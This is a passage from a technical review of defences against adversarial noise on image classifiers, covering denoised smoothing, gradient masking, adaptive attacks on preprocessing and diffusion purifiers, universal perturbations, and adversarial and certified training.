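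FreqPure looks the most exposed because it deliberately copies low-frequency content back from the attacked picture, on the grounds that attacks damage high frequencies more than low ones. However, its measurements come from per-image attacks and give the damage relative to the picture's strength at each frequency. Natural pictures are weak at high frequencies, so even noise spread evenly across frequencies would appear to do more damage there.

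How much FreqPure would copy depends on its settings. The setting that worked best on CIFAR-10 restored the strength only of waves that repeat fewer than three times across the picture. In a picture 256 pixels wide, that setting would cover only waves longer than about 85 pixels, so it would leave out a 36-pixel band.

### Denoised smoothing

Randomised smoothing replaces a single prediction with a vote. The defender makes many copies of a picture, adds different Gaussian noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common label. A small change to the picture can shift the vote only slightly, so a large enough majority proves that no change below a certain size can alter the label.

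Ordinary classifiers cope badly with heavy Gaussian noise. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, therefore put a trained denoiser $D$ in front of a fixed classifier $f$. The combined prediction for picture $x$ is

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr\big[f(D(x+\eta))=c\big],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise at each pixel value. The denoiser only has to remove the Gaussian noise that the defender adds, so its training requires no adversarial examples.

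On CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues got better certificates by training the denoiser to preserve the label that the classifier gives to the clean picture, so matching the clean pixels was again not the best target. If they could not see inside the classifier, they trained the denoiser on substitute networks, which let them add the defence to commercial image-recognition services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai.

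Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common label over the noisy copies and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. The prediction stays the same for every change with a Euclidean norm below

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For example, with $\sigma=0.25$ on the 0–1 pixel scale, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the radius is 0.32. In practice the defender estimates the probabilities from a sample of copies and uses a cautious lower limit for $p_A$ and an upper limit for $p_B$. The result is therefore a proof with a small, stated chance of error.

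### How far the proof reaches

A pattern that changes every pixel value by $\varepsilon$ moves a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels a Euclidean distance of

$$\|s\|_2=\varepsilon\sqrt{224\times224\times3}\approx 388\,\varepsilon .$$

This distance is about 24.3 at 16/255 and about 12.2 at 8/255. A smooth wave that reaches 16/255 only at its peaks moves the picture by about 17.2.

Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the defence classifies correctly with a proved radius at least as large as the one stated. Salman and colleagues give these figures for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, alongside those of a 2019 method by Cohen and colleagues that trains the classifier itself on noisy pictures. The second column converts each radius into an equal change at every pixel value:

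| Radius | Equal change, in grey levels | Classifier trained on noise | Denoiser, classifier known | Denoiser, classifier hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.16 | 62% | 50% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 52% | 33% | 31% |
| 0.75 | 0.49 | 45% | 20% | 19% |
| 1.0 | 0.66 | 39% | 14% | 12% |
| 1.25 | 0.82 | 34% | 11% | 7% |
| 1.5 | 0.99 | 29% | 6% | 4% |

The denoiser clearly improves on smoothing an unmodified classifier, which had 4% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. But a full-strength pattern at 16/255 lies at about 16 times the largest radius in the table, and one at 8/255 lies at about eight times that radius.

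Better denoisers can raise the percentages, and Liu and Wei recount that researchers have since used diffusion models for this purpose. But better denoisers cannot easily close a gap of this size. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, the radius at 99.9% confidence is only about $3.8\sigma$. Certifying a distance of 24.3 would then require $\sigma$ of about 6.4, more than six times the range from black to white, and no denoiser could recover a photograph from that much noise.

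The difficulty arises partly because a Euclidean guarantee must cover every possible change within a given distance. A distance of 24.3 is enough to turn a square of 14 by 14 pixels from black to white anywhere in the picture. Certified training for universal perturbations aims at a narrower guarantee, about one pattern added to many pictures. The gap is also much smaller for tiny pictures. On CIFAR-10, changing every pixel value by 8/255 amounts to a distance of 1.7, and denoised smoothing certified 13% of pictures at a radius of 1.5.

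The proof covers only patterns within the radius, so a pattern outside it may still fail to fool the classifier. Smoothing might help against fine procedural noise, because the denoiser may remove it along with the Gaussian noise. Voting helps less against broad bands, because the attacker's pattern is the same in every copy and doesn't average out as the random noise does.

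## Does a preprocessing defence hold when the attacker knows about it?

Most of the preprocessing defences that researchers have re-tested lose nearly all their protection once the attacker takes them into account. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) put JPEG compression in front of a ResNet-50 and attacked ImageNet pictures with perturbations of up to 8/255. Accuracy was 60.8% when the attacker did not know about the compression and 0.2% when the attacker did. Nearly all the evidence comes from attacks computed for one image at a time, but the few results on universal noise suggest that simple image transformations do not stop it either.

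### How a defence can hide the gradient

Most strong attacks follow the classifier's gradient. When a cleaning step $g$ stands in front of the classifier $f$, the gradient has to pass through both:

$$\nabla_x \mathcal L\big(f(g(x))\big)=J_g(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_z \mathcal L\big(f(z)\big)\Big|_{z=g(x)} ,$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the classification loss and $J_g$ contains the derivatives of the cleaning step. If $J_g$ is zero or wrong, the attack gets no useful direction, although the classifier is as easy to fool as before.

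Rounding pixel values to eight levels makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. For example, raising a pixel from 88 to 89 leaves its rounded value at 73, but raising it from 88 to 96 moves the rounded value from 73 to 109. An attack that takes tiny steps along the gradient therefore makes no progress, while an attacker who ignores the gradient can do more damage than without the rounding.

Researchers call this gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence can cause it. The defence may contain a step with no usable derivative, such as rounding. It may draw random numbers, so that a gradient computed for one draw is wrong for the next. Or it may run a network many times in a row, which makes the gradient shrink towards zero or grow uncontrollably.

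They also warn that gradient masking is likely if an attack without gradients beats one that uses them, if random guessing finds errors that the gradient attack missed, or if accuracy hardly falls as the attack budget grows.

Procedural noise is useful here because it requires no gradients, so gradient masking cannot stop it. If random Perlin patterns cause more errors than a full-knowledge gradient attack at the same budget, the gradient attack is probably failing. If the gradient attack causes more errors, that does not prove the defence is sound.

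### Two tools for testing a defence properly

Backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA, deals with steps that have no usable derivative. The tester sends the picture through the real defence but replaces the difficult step with a smooth stand-in when computing the gradient. A cleaned picture looks much like the original, so the simplest stand-in is no change at all:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\ \approx\ \nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z=g(x)} .$$

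Each step is slightly wrong, but over many steps the errors matter little. Testers can also train a small network to imitate the defence and use that network's gradient. Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in for the whole attack, rather than just for the gradient, worked far less well or not at all.

Expectation over transformation, or EOT, deals with randomness. If the defence applies a random transformation $t$, the tester computes the gradient for several draws and averages them:

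$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb E_t\big[f(t(x))\big]=\mathbb E_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big].$$

The resulting perturbation should work for most draws, so the attacker does not need to know which one the defender will use.

### Input transformations in the 2018 study

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Five of the seven alter the input. One of these, Defense-GAN, rebuilds each picture with a generative model. It was the defence that broke only partly, keeping 55% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The results for the other four were:

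| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy its developers reported under attack | Accuracy under an attack designed for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total-variation minimisation, image quilting and simpler filters | ImageNet | over 60% for the strongest | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The first row comes from *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* by Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), who judged total-variation minimisation and image quilting very effective. Quilting rebuilds a picture from small patches of clean pictures. Both methods are random and have no usable derivative, so Athalye and colleagues combined the two tools. They chose a random wrong label for each picture, and their attack made the classifier output that label every time.

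Xie and colleagues tested their random resizing defence against an attack that covered a small, fixed set of sizes and positions. They considered an attack over the full range computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues broke the defence by averaging over random draws from the full range, even when they counted a success only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

PixelDefend uses a generative model to replace a suspect picture with a similar but more probable one. The PixelDefend paper also dismissed a full attack, because the gradient vanishes as it passes back through so many steps. BPDA avoids this by skipping those steps when it computes the gradient.

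These attacks work so well partly because they still succeed when most of the noise is removed. Niu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses*, tested this by deleting parts of the noise while leaving the picture untouched, which no real defender can do. A one-step attack at 8/255 reduced a ResNet-152's accuracy from 79% on clean images to 11%. With a random 80% of the noise removed, accuracy was still only 17%.

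Niu and colleagues also split the noise from a many-step attack into one broad and three fine frequency bands. At 8/255, deleting any single band left accuracy at 2% or less, but deleting the broad band and two of the fine ones raised it to 70%. A filter that removes only fine detail therefore leaves plenty of noise that an attacker can use.

### When a denoiser weakens a robust classifier

Adding a denoiser may make a classifier easier to attack if the classifier has already gone through adversarial training. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) measured this in *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, using adversarially trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The attacker knew every parameter of both the denoiser and the classifier. The first column of results uses AutoAttack on a classifier trained with TRADES. The second uses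 40 gradient steps on a classifier with ordinary adversarial training.

| Denoiser | TRADES classifier, AutoAttack | Ordinary adversarial training, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 43.3% |
| APE-G | 16.4% | 27.4% |
| High-level representation guided denoiser | 17.4% | 7.9% |
| NRP | 18.5% | 13.7% |
| Joint adversarial training | 43.3% | 41.7% |

The three older denoisers cut the TRADES classifier's robust accuracy by more than half. An attacker can fool the denoiser as well as the classifier. In one test by Zhou and colleagues, the attacked pictures were an average distance of 7.5 from the clean ones, while the denoiser's output was 18.7 away. The attack had made the denoiser amplify the noise, so the picture could change by far more than the attacker's budget allowed.

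A denoiser is vulnerable to an attacker who knows about it partly because developers usually train it on attacks computed against the classifier alone, so its training data includes no attacks aimed at the denoiser itself. When Zhou and colleagues retrained two of the older denoisers on attacks against the whole pipeline, robust accuracy rose considerably but did not fully recover.

The proposed remedy is joint adversarial training. Each training step finds the perturbation that most disturbs the classifier's internal responses after denoising, then adjusts the denoiser to restore the right label and keep both the internal responses and the pixels close to those of the clean picture. Despite the method's name, the classifier stays fixed in the main version.

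This repairs the damage but adds almost nothing. With the new denoiser, robust accuracy is 0.8 points below that of the TRADES classifier alone in one test and 1.6 points below in the other. Zhou and colleagues also trained a denoiser jointly with its classifier, then used that denoiser with other classifiers. Robust accuracy in the second test was then 43.9%, 0.6 points higher than with no denoiser. The main version raised clean accuracy slightly, from 82.4% to 83.7%.

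In other tests, too, cleaning added little to a robust classifier. Athalye and colleagues found that PixelDefend gave an adversarially trained classifier no extra robustness. Räber and colleagues put a learned compression model in front of 11 of the best published robust ImageNet classifiers and attacked the whole pipeline at 8/255. All 11 were 5 to 8 points less accurate than they were without compression.

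### Learned compression under stronger attacks

A learned compression model is a neural network that squeezes a picture into a short code and rebuilds it. Some are trained to keep pixel error low, while others are trained to produce realistic pictures, even if that means inventing plausible detail. Räber and colleagues tested both sorts with a ResNet-50 at 8/255:

| Compression | Clean | Oblivious attack | Gradient through the defence, 10 steps | Strongest adaptive attack |
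|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.3% | 60.8% | 5.2% | 0.2% |
| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 27.2% | 78.7% | under 0.1% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0% | 44.1% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 57.4% | 23.9% | 21.2% |

Hyperprior is a clear example of gradient masking. An attacker who used its gradient did no damage, while one who did not know the defence was there cut accuracy to 27.2%. Replacing the gradient with random numbers gave nearly the same result as using the real one. An attack finally broke the defence by using gradients from a network trained to imitate Hyperprior.

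Räber and colleagues argue that realism gives real protection, because CRDR's high-realism setting does better in every comparison. But its advantage at 8/255 shrinks as the attack gets longer. On 5,000 images, the high-realism setting kept 24.4% accuracy after 10 steps, 8.9% after 100 and 6.5% after 400. At 4/255, it kept 19.2% after 400 steps, against 7.7% for the low-realism setting. Some of the gap arises because the high-realism setting is about 16 percentage points more accurate on clean images.

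Repeating a defence can make it look stronger than it is. Against 50 rounds of JPEG compression, an attack that computed its gradient through all 50 rounds left accuracy at 67.9%. When Räber and colleagues computed the gradient through only one round and tested the resulting attack on the same 50-round defence, accuracy was 7.1%.

### Diffusion purifiers under stronger attacks

Diffusion purifiers are the hardest to test because they are random and slow. In their first attempt, Räber and colleagues trained a network to imitate a purifier that Minjong Lee and Dongwoo Kim published in 2023, then used the network's gradients to attack 100 pictures at 8/255. Accuracy was 69% under attack and 68% on clean pictures, so this test alone could have made the purifier seem unbreakable.

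The second attempt used the purifier's true gradients, averaged over random draws. To keep the computation manageable, Räber and colleagues cut the purifier to nine diffusion steps, which weakened it, and used only 64 pictures, all classified correctly with the purifier before the attack. They ran 100 attack steps at 8/255 and classified every picture after each step. Accuracy averaged 28.1% over the last 50 steps. Only nine of the 64 pictures (14.1%) were classified correctly after every step.

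The 14.1% is a worst-case figure, and it partly reflects chance. The purifier is random, so it sometimes spoils a picture that nobody has attacked. A picture that fails 2% of the time by chance has an 87% probability of failing at least once in 100 tries. The average of 28.1% is a better guide to what a single attempt would achieve. Since the purifier's clean accuracy is 70.7%, that average corresponds to about 20% of all pictures.

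Liu and Wei question whether averaging over random draws is enough. They fixed the purifier's random numbers and let the attacker use the same ones:

| Test | Clean | One draw, not shared with the attacker | Averaged over draws | Draw shared with the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 86% | 71.9% | 59.3% | 23.7% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 67–69% | 63.7% | 59.0% | 29.5% |

They argue that an averaged attack amounts to a transfer attack, because the attacker optimises against the average of many purifiers and the defender then uses only one. On CIFAR-10, the averaged perturbation had a correlation of only 0.17 with the best perturbation for the purifier the defender drew.

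Whether 23.7% is a fair score depends on what the attacker can know. Athalye and colleagues assume the attacker knows the distribution of the random numbers but not their values, which a defender can easily keep secret. Under that assumption, the last column overstates the danger, though it does show how little of the protection comes from the cleaning itself. Liu and Wei predict that averaging over many more draws would bring the attack closer to the best possible one, so the 59% figures may fall with more computation.

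Some protection remains, and it depends on how strongly the purifier shrinks the differences between nearby pictures. On CIFAR-10, with the draw shared, ten steps of added noise shrank those differences to 55% of their original size and left 0.1% accuracy. With 150 steps, they shrank to 20% and accuracy was 35.3%.

### Universal patterns made with the defence in mind

Both tools carry over to universal noise. An attacker who knows the defence can look for one pattern $s$ that does well on average over pictures and over the defence's random draws:

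$$\max_{\|s\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb E_{x}\,\mathbb E_{t}\Big[\mathcal L\big(f(g_t(x+s)),\,\tau(x)\big)\Big],$$

where $g_t$ is the cleaning step with random draw $t$ and $\tau(x)$ is the true category. The pattern has to work on pictures and draws that the attacker has not seen, so the attacker cannot tailor it to one draw. For universal noise, averaging is therefore a more suitable test of a diffusion purifier than sharing the draw.

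In *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (ICML), Xu and Singh (2024) optimise a pattern in much this way, but for a slightly different problem. A pattern printed on a sticker over a camera lens may be rotated, shifted or faded before it combines with the scene, so they transform the pattern before adding it to the picture.

Their algorithm checks each update on a random sample of transformations and keeps improving the pattern until enough of the transformed copies work. The sample size comes from a standard statistical bound. To estimate the share of working copies to within $\psi$, with probability at least $1-\phi$, the algorithm needs

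$$n\ \ge\ \frac{1}{2\psi^2}\ln\frac{2}{\phi}$$

samples. Xu and Singh set both values to 0.05, which gives 738. The bound assumes that the transformed patterns follow a known distribution, which does not hold for rotations and similar changes, so there it serves only as a guide.

They tested the patterns on Inception v3 with 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The limit was on the Euclidean norm and used rescaled pixel values, so the results are not comparable with those at a fixed fraction of 255. The hardest mix combined rotation by up to 10 degrees with small shifts, shearing, scaling and changes in brightness:

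| Measure | Pattern from the 2016 algorithm | Transformation-resistant pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Labels changed, no transformation | 95.5% | 91.3% |
| Labels changed on average, pattern transformed before adding | 13.6% | 75.3% |
| Transformed copies that change at least 60% of labels | 0.0% | 86.4% |
| Labels changed, whole attacked picture transformed | 75.6% | 91.7% |

The last row matters most for preprocessing, because a filter acts on the picture and the noise together. In that test, even the ordinary pattern kept most of its effect. Rotating the finished picture keeps the pattern aligned with the scene, whereas rotating the pattern alone breaks its alignment with both the scene and the pixel grid. Some of the labels changed only because the network had not learned to handle rotated pictures.

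Xu and Singh also made a pattern for an attacker who does not know which transformation to expect. They optimised it against random mixtures of changes to a picture's frequencies, geometry and colours. They then damaged copies of the pattern in ways the optimisation had not used. After JPEG compression, 73.3% of the copies still changed at least 60% of labels. For four kinds of blur, the figure ranged from 66.5% to 81.0%. For a pattern optimised only against fog, the JPEG figure was 3.9%, so the variety in the optimisation mattered.

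These tests again damaged the pattern before adding it to the picture. For blur, this order makes little difference to the noise, though a real filter would also blur the picture. JPEG involves rounding, so that result may not hold exactly when the whole picture is compressed. Xu and Singh did not test trained denoisers or diffusion purifiers, and they note that their patterns are less effective against adversarially trained classifiers.

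### Whether oblivious tests still count

A defender might reply that many real attackers never see the defence. Someone who pastes a Perlin texture over a photograph may not know that the website compresses its uploads. For that attacker, the relevant JPEG figure is 60.8%, while the 0.2% figure applies to a threat that may never arise. Athalye and colleagues accept a version of this point for image quilting, which may be stronger against an attacker who lacks full information about the process.

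The reply is reasonable, but the oblivious score may not carry over to another classifier. Räber and colleagues repeated the oblivious JPEG test with a vision transformer instead of the ResNet-50. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 15.3% at 8/255, and to 1.7% at 16/255.

An attacker may also get past a defence without knowing about it. Xu and Singh's general-purpose pattern could be made without knowing which transformation would be applied. In another test, they made a pattern on Inception v3 and tried transformed copies of it on other networks. Of these copies, 65.2% still changed at least 60% of labels on MobileNet, a smaller network, and 35.1% did so on a vision transformer.

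An attacker can also find adversarial noise by querying the model, and Co and colleagues needed only about 5,000 queries to find a strong Perlin pattern. If a filter processes each image before it reaches the classifier, the outputs already reflect the filter's effect, so the same search would favour textures that survive filtering. Athalye and colleagues argue that any convincing test should let the attacker send queries and know the model's design and training method.

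None of these experiments measures how often real attackers know about a defence. The computation required may deter some of them. Attacking 64 pictures through the shortened diffusion purifier took two days on two data-centre graphics processors. That would discourage anyone who has to repeat the work for each picture, but the maker of a universal pattern does it only once and can pass the pattern on to people who know nothing about the defence.

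## How does training make a model resist universal noise?

Adversarial training attacks the training images and teaches the model to classify them correctly anyway. The protection is in the model's weights, so there is no separate cleaning step for an attacker to work around. On CIFAR-10, a network trained against per-image attacks at 8/255 lost only about one point of accuracy to universal patterns at the same budget. The drawbacks are lower accuracy on clean images and much more computation. Several newer methods reduce both by training against universal noise directly.

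### The min-max problem and one training step

Ordinary training looks for the weights $\theta$ that give the lowest average loss on the training images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that problem:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathcal L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

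For each image $x$ with true label $y$, the inner maximization finds the worst perturbation $\delta$ within the budget. The outer minimization finds the weights that do best against such perturbations.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the training program approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x\mathcal L\big(f_\theta(x^t),y\big)\Big).$$

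Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ moves any pixel value outside the budget back to the budget's edge. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8/255 and seven steps of 2/255 each.

Each training step starts with a batch of images. The program moves each image to a random point within the budget, then takes the seven attack steps. A pixel value that was 100 in the original might start at 103, rise to 105 and 107, and then stop at 108, the budget's limit. The program then computes how the loss on the attacked images depends on the weights, and adjusts the weights to lower that loss. For the next batch, it computes a new attack against the updated network. Each training step therefore takes eight gradient computations, where ordinary training takes one.

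Mądry and colleagues checked that this approximate attack is good enough by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations with nearly the same loss, so other gradient attacks are unlikely to find one with a much higher loss.

Training on weaker attacks gives less protection. Networks trained on large one-step attacks learned to handle those perturbations but had no resistance to PGD. Training against PGD also failed in very small networks, which ended up giving every picture the same label. A wide network trained the same way reached 45.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step attack and 87.3% on clean images, compared with 95.2% clean accuracy after ordinary training. Attacks computed on an ordinary network lowered the robust network's accuracy only to 86.0%.

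### Variants in published model collections

Many pre-trained robust models use PGD training as described above. Others use TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, designed to control how much clean accuracy the model gives up. They split the errors under attack into images that the model gets wrong anyway and images that it gets right but that lie within $\varepsilon$ of a decision boundary. TRADES has one term for each:

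$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E\Big[\mathcal L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\frac1\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathcal L\big(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

The first term rewards the right answer on the clean image. The second penalises any difference between the answers on the clean and attacked images, whether or not they are right. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes the usual measure of that difference, the KL divergence, which compares two sets of label probabilities.

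Zhang and colleagues use an artificial example to show why accuracy on clean inputs can conflict with accuracy under attack. Suppose the input is a single number and the correct category alternates every $\varepsilon$ along the line. A classifier that is perfect on clean inputs is wrong on every input under attack, because an attacker can always push the input into the neighbouring stretch. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time in both cases.

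The same conflict is milder on real images. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of about 8/255, raising the weight $1/\lambda$ from 0.1 to 5 increased a ResNet-18's robust accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered its clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. With a larger network and a weight of 6, TRADES reached 56.6% robust and 84.9% clean accuracy.

Ensemble adversarial training, which Tramèr and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains a model partly on attacks generated against other fixed, pre-trained networks. The model cannot weaken those attacks by distorting its own gradients. The method suits defenders who expect attacks transferred from other models, and procedural noise also comes from outside the model. Mądry and colleagues object that it does not stop a white-box attacker, because PGD still reliably finds adversarial examples for networks trained this way.

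Feature-denoising blocks change the network itself. Sun and colleagues list them among defences that alter a model's architecture. Xie, Wu and colleagues introduced them in 2019 to smooth the noise that an attack causes in the network's internal responses. If $h_i$ is the response at position $i$, a typical block computes

$$z_i=\frac1{C_i}\sum_j w(h_i,h_j)\,h_j ,$$

where the weight $w$ is larger for positions with similar responses and $C_i$ makes the weights add up to 1. A small trainable layer then processes $z_i$, and the block adds the result back to $h_i$ so that useful detail is not lost.

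This averaging alone would probably not remove a texture that repeats across the picture, because it would average similar parts of the texture with one another. The blocks are therefore not a complete defence, and their developers combine them with PGD training.

### Why per-image robustness covers universal noise

None of these variants trains on universal patterns, but per-image training covers them at the same budget. With $\hat k(x)$ again for the model's label and $\tau(x)$ for the true one,

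$$\min_{\|s\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\Pr_x\big[\hat k(x+s)=\tau(x)\big]\ \ \ge\ \ \Pr_x\big[\hat k(x+s)=\tau(x)\ \text{for every}\ \|s\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\big].$$

The left side is accuracy against the most harmful single pattern, and the right side is accuracy when the attacker can choose a different perturbation for each image. Every image classified correctly on the right is also classified correctly on the left, whichever pattern the attacker picks. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2019) proves the same relation for the average loss.

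Accuracy can be much higher under a universal pattern than under per-image attacks. Suppose a model misclassifies each of three images under a different pattern, but classifies it correctly under the other two. Per-image accuracy is then zero, but accuracy against any one of these patterns is two-thirds. In *Universal Adversarial Training*, Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) tested a PGD-trained network on CIFAR-10 with noise limited to 8/255. It kept 45.8% accuracy under a per-image attack and 86.1% under the strongest universal pattern they found.

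At 8/255, a model's accuracy against any Perlin or Gabor texture therefore can't be lower than its true robust accuracy, even if the attacker tries thousands of textures and keeps the most effective one.

That minimum does not carry over to larger budgets. Tests with procedural noise often use 12/255 or 16/255, and a model trained at 4/255 or 8/255 may fail at those levels. Shafahi and colleagues write that universal attacks on ImageNet usually use about 10/255, whereas per-image attacks can do considerable damage at 2/255. In 2018 they knew of no ImageNet model that could resist untargeted per-image attacks at 10/255.

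Robustness under one norm also does not carry over to another. On a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, robustness up to a Euclidean distance of 3 would cover a pattern that changes every colour value by the maximum allowed amount only if that amount is no more than about 2/255.

The published robust accuracy may also be too high, because an attack that misses some perturbations overstates it. Shafahi and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network on one-step attacks. Its accuracy was 95.2% under a one-step attack, 51.0% under a universal pattern and 0.0% under PGD. The PGD result means the true per-image figure was zero, so the inequality holds, although the one-step result seems to contradict it. The network also did better under the one-step attack than on clean images (91.4%), a clear sign that the one-step test was unreliable.

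### Training against one pattern

Shafahi and colleagues train against universal noise directly by moving the maximum outside the average:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\mathcal L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),y_i\big).$$

Computing a new universal pattern for every batch would take far too long, so their method updates a single pattern throughout training. For each batch, it adjusts the weights to classify the images correctly with the current pattern added. It then changes the pattern in the direction that raises the average loss on that batch, and projects it back inside the budget. This takes two gradient computations per batch. A faster version gets both updates from one backward pass, so it takes about as long as ordinary training.

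On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with universal patterns computed separately for each trained network, accuracy was:

| Training | Approximate cost | Clean | Universal pattern | Per-image PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1× | 95.2% | 9.2% | 0.0% |
| One-step, per image | 2× | 91.4% | 51.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD, per image | 8× | 87.3% | 86.1% | 45.8% |
| Universal | 2× | 93.5% | 91.8% | 17.2% |
| Universal, low-cost | 1× | 93.5% | 86.1% | not reported |

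On clean images and universal noise, universal training did better than PGD training, with about a quarter of the computation. It was much less effective against per-image attacks, so resistance to universal noise is weak evidence of resistance to perturbations chosen for each image.

The method needs little enough compute to be used on ImageNet. Under universal patterns at 10/255, the small network AlexNet kept 42.0% accuracy after universal training and 28.3% after a version that needs less compute, compared with 3.9% after ordinary training. Clean accuracy fell from 56.4% to 49.5% with universal training and 48.4% with the lower-compute version. A universally trained ResNet-101 kept 74.4% accuracy under attack, compared with 7.2% after ordinary training.

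### Sharing a pattern within small groups

Mummadi and colleagues doubt that a single, slowly changing pattern can keep up with the network's weights. Their method, shared adversarial training, computes new perturbations for every batch, as PGD training does. But it divides the batch into groups of $s$ images and computes one perturbation for each group. When $s=1$, this is ordinary per-image training. Larger groups bring the training problem closer to the universal one. If $\rho^{(s)}$ is the worst average loss with groups of size $s$, and $d$ is the batch size, then

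$$\rho^{(1)}\ge\rho^{(2)}\ge\rho^{(4)}\ge\dots\ge\rho^{(d)}\ge\rho_{\text{universal}} .$$

The images in a group share one perturbation, but each would change it in a different direction. Without a limit on the loss for each image, the attack could raise the average loss by making the model extremely wrong about one image without affecting the others. Mummadi and colleagues therefore cap this loss, so the attack gains nothing more from an image once the model gives its true category a probability below 0.2. Shafahi and colleagues use a similar cap when they compute universal patterns.

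Mummadi and colleagues measure robustness as the smallest budget at which they can find a universal pattern that causes 75% errors. With groups of 64 images for CIFAR-10 and 32 for a 200-category subset of ImageNet, the results were:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Shared training, no loss of clean accuracy | Shared training, some loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 14.9/255 (93.3% clean) | 22.7/255 | 44.1/255 (90% clean) |
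| ImageNet subset | 8.4/255 (77.6% clean) | 15.0/255 | 25.6/255 (72.7% clean) |

On CIFAR-10, per-image training came within about 5/255 of these budgets at the same clean accuracy, so most of the benefit came from adversarial training itself. Sharing perturbations took no extra time, as both methods needed 189 seconds per pass through the training set, compared with more than 3,100 for two older defences that precompute universal patterns.

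The 75% threshold makes the models look more robust than a lower threshold would. A model that withstands 44/255 by this measure may misclassify half of the images at a much smaller budget.

In a test on street scenes, training a segmentation network only against universal noise (shared training) protected it less against per-image perturbations than per-image training did. The attacker tried to make the network label every scene as if it were one particular other scene. Per-image training raised the size of universal perturbation needed from 19.9/255 to 62.5/255, and shared training raised it to 111.7/255. For perturbations made for each image, the size needed was 5.9/255 after shared training and 11/255 after per-image training. This is probably because a per-image perturbation can erase edges in the picture, while a universal one can only add structure, since its maker does not know where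 the edges will be.

### Certified training

PGD may miss the worst perturbation, so adversarial training proves nothing. Certified training replaces the attack with an upper limit on the damage that any perturbation could do. The simplest way to get that limit is to pass a range of values through the network instead of a single image. If a layer computes $Wx+b$ and each input lies within $r$ of a central value $c$, the outputs lie within

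$$|W|\,r\quad\text{of}\quad Wc+b ,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. If the lowest possible score for the true category is still above the highest possible score for every other category, no perturbation within the range can change the label. The ranges widen with each layer, though, and training with very wide ranges greatly reduces clean accuracy.

In a separate paper from their work on transformation-resistant patterns, Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, reduce this loss with a method called CITRUS. A pattern that fools only one image is not much of a universal attack, so CITRUS ignores it. It computes a perturbation $v_j$ for every image in a small batch, adds each one to the other images, and trains on a small range of radius $\tau$ around the result:

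$$\sum_{j\neq i}\mathcal L_{\text{range}}\big(x_i+v_j,\ y_i,\ \tau\big).$$

Training never exposes image $i$ to its own perturbation $v_i$. When Xu and Singh included that perturbation, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 63.1% to 50.2% and certified accuracy hardly changed.

To certify a finished network, a checker takes five test images at a time and calculates a lower limit on how many keep the right label under the worst single pattern. A pattern for the whole test set cannot do more damage than patterns chosen separately for each group of five, so the average is a valid minimum. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the results were:

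| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified against any single pattern |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, per image | 87.3% | 0.0% |
| Universal | 94.3% | 0.9% |
| Universal, separate pattern for each category | 94.9% | 1.5% |
| SABR, per-image certified | 52.4% | 41.6% |
| CITRUS | 63.1% | 39.9% |

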